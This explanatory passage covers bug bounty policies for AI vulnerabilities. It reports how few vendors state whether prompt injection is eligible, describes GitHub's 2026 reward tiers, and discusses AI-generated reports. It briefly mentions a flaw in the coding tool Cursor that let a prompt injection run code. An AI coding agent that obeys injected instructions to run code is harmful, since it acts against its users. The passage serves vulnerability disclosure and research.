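Clear rules on prompt injection itself are even rarer. Piao and colleagues found that 18% of the vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. They counted only 14 statements on whether prompt injection was eligible, of which ten accepted it and four excluded it. Google's AI VRP and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty are newer than the study, so the situation has improved at least at the largest companies. A vendor may still fix a type of flaw that its policy doesn't mention. The policy for the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but its maker patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Rules about publication are more common, but only about half of the policies had a section on disclosure.

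### AI-generated reports and GitHub's new rules

Injection is especially prone to unchecked AI-generated reports, since a model can reword one attack in many ways and write a confident report about each. Google responded to the general rise in AI-generated reports by cutting its standard rewards for Chrome in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google also gives extra consideration to reports that suggest a fix.

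For reports filed from 27 July, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) set fixed rewards and created a permanent tier for invited researchers. Earlier that year, GitHub had welcomed research done with AI tools as long as a person validated the result, and had replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings, according to a summary of GitHub's post.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
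|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level, and a critical flaw had previously earned from $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers qualify for the VIP tier with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings. A researcher who qualifies with four medium findings earns $8,000 for them, while an invited researcher would earn $30,000.

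Paying by the reporter's record is easier to defend as a way to ration reviewers' time than as a measure of harm, because a flaw endangers the same people whoever finds it. Checking a false report can take as long as checking a true one, and a researcher with several confirmed findings is less likely to waste that time. The risk is that a capable newcomer who finds a critical injection will take it elsewhere or publish it.

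GitHub also limits submissions from people whose HackerOne "signal" score is below a threshold. Newcomers can file up to four reports while they build a record. A newcomer with four wordings of one injection would therefore do better to put them in a single report, with a success count for each, and save the other three reports for different flaws.
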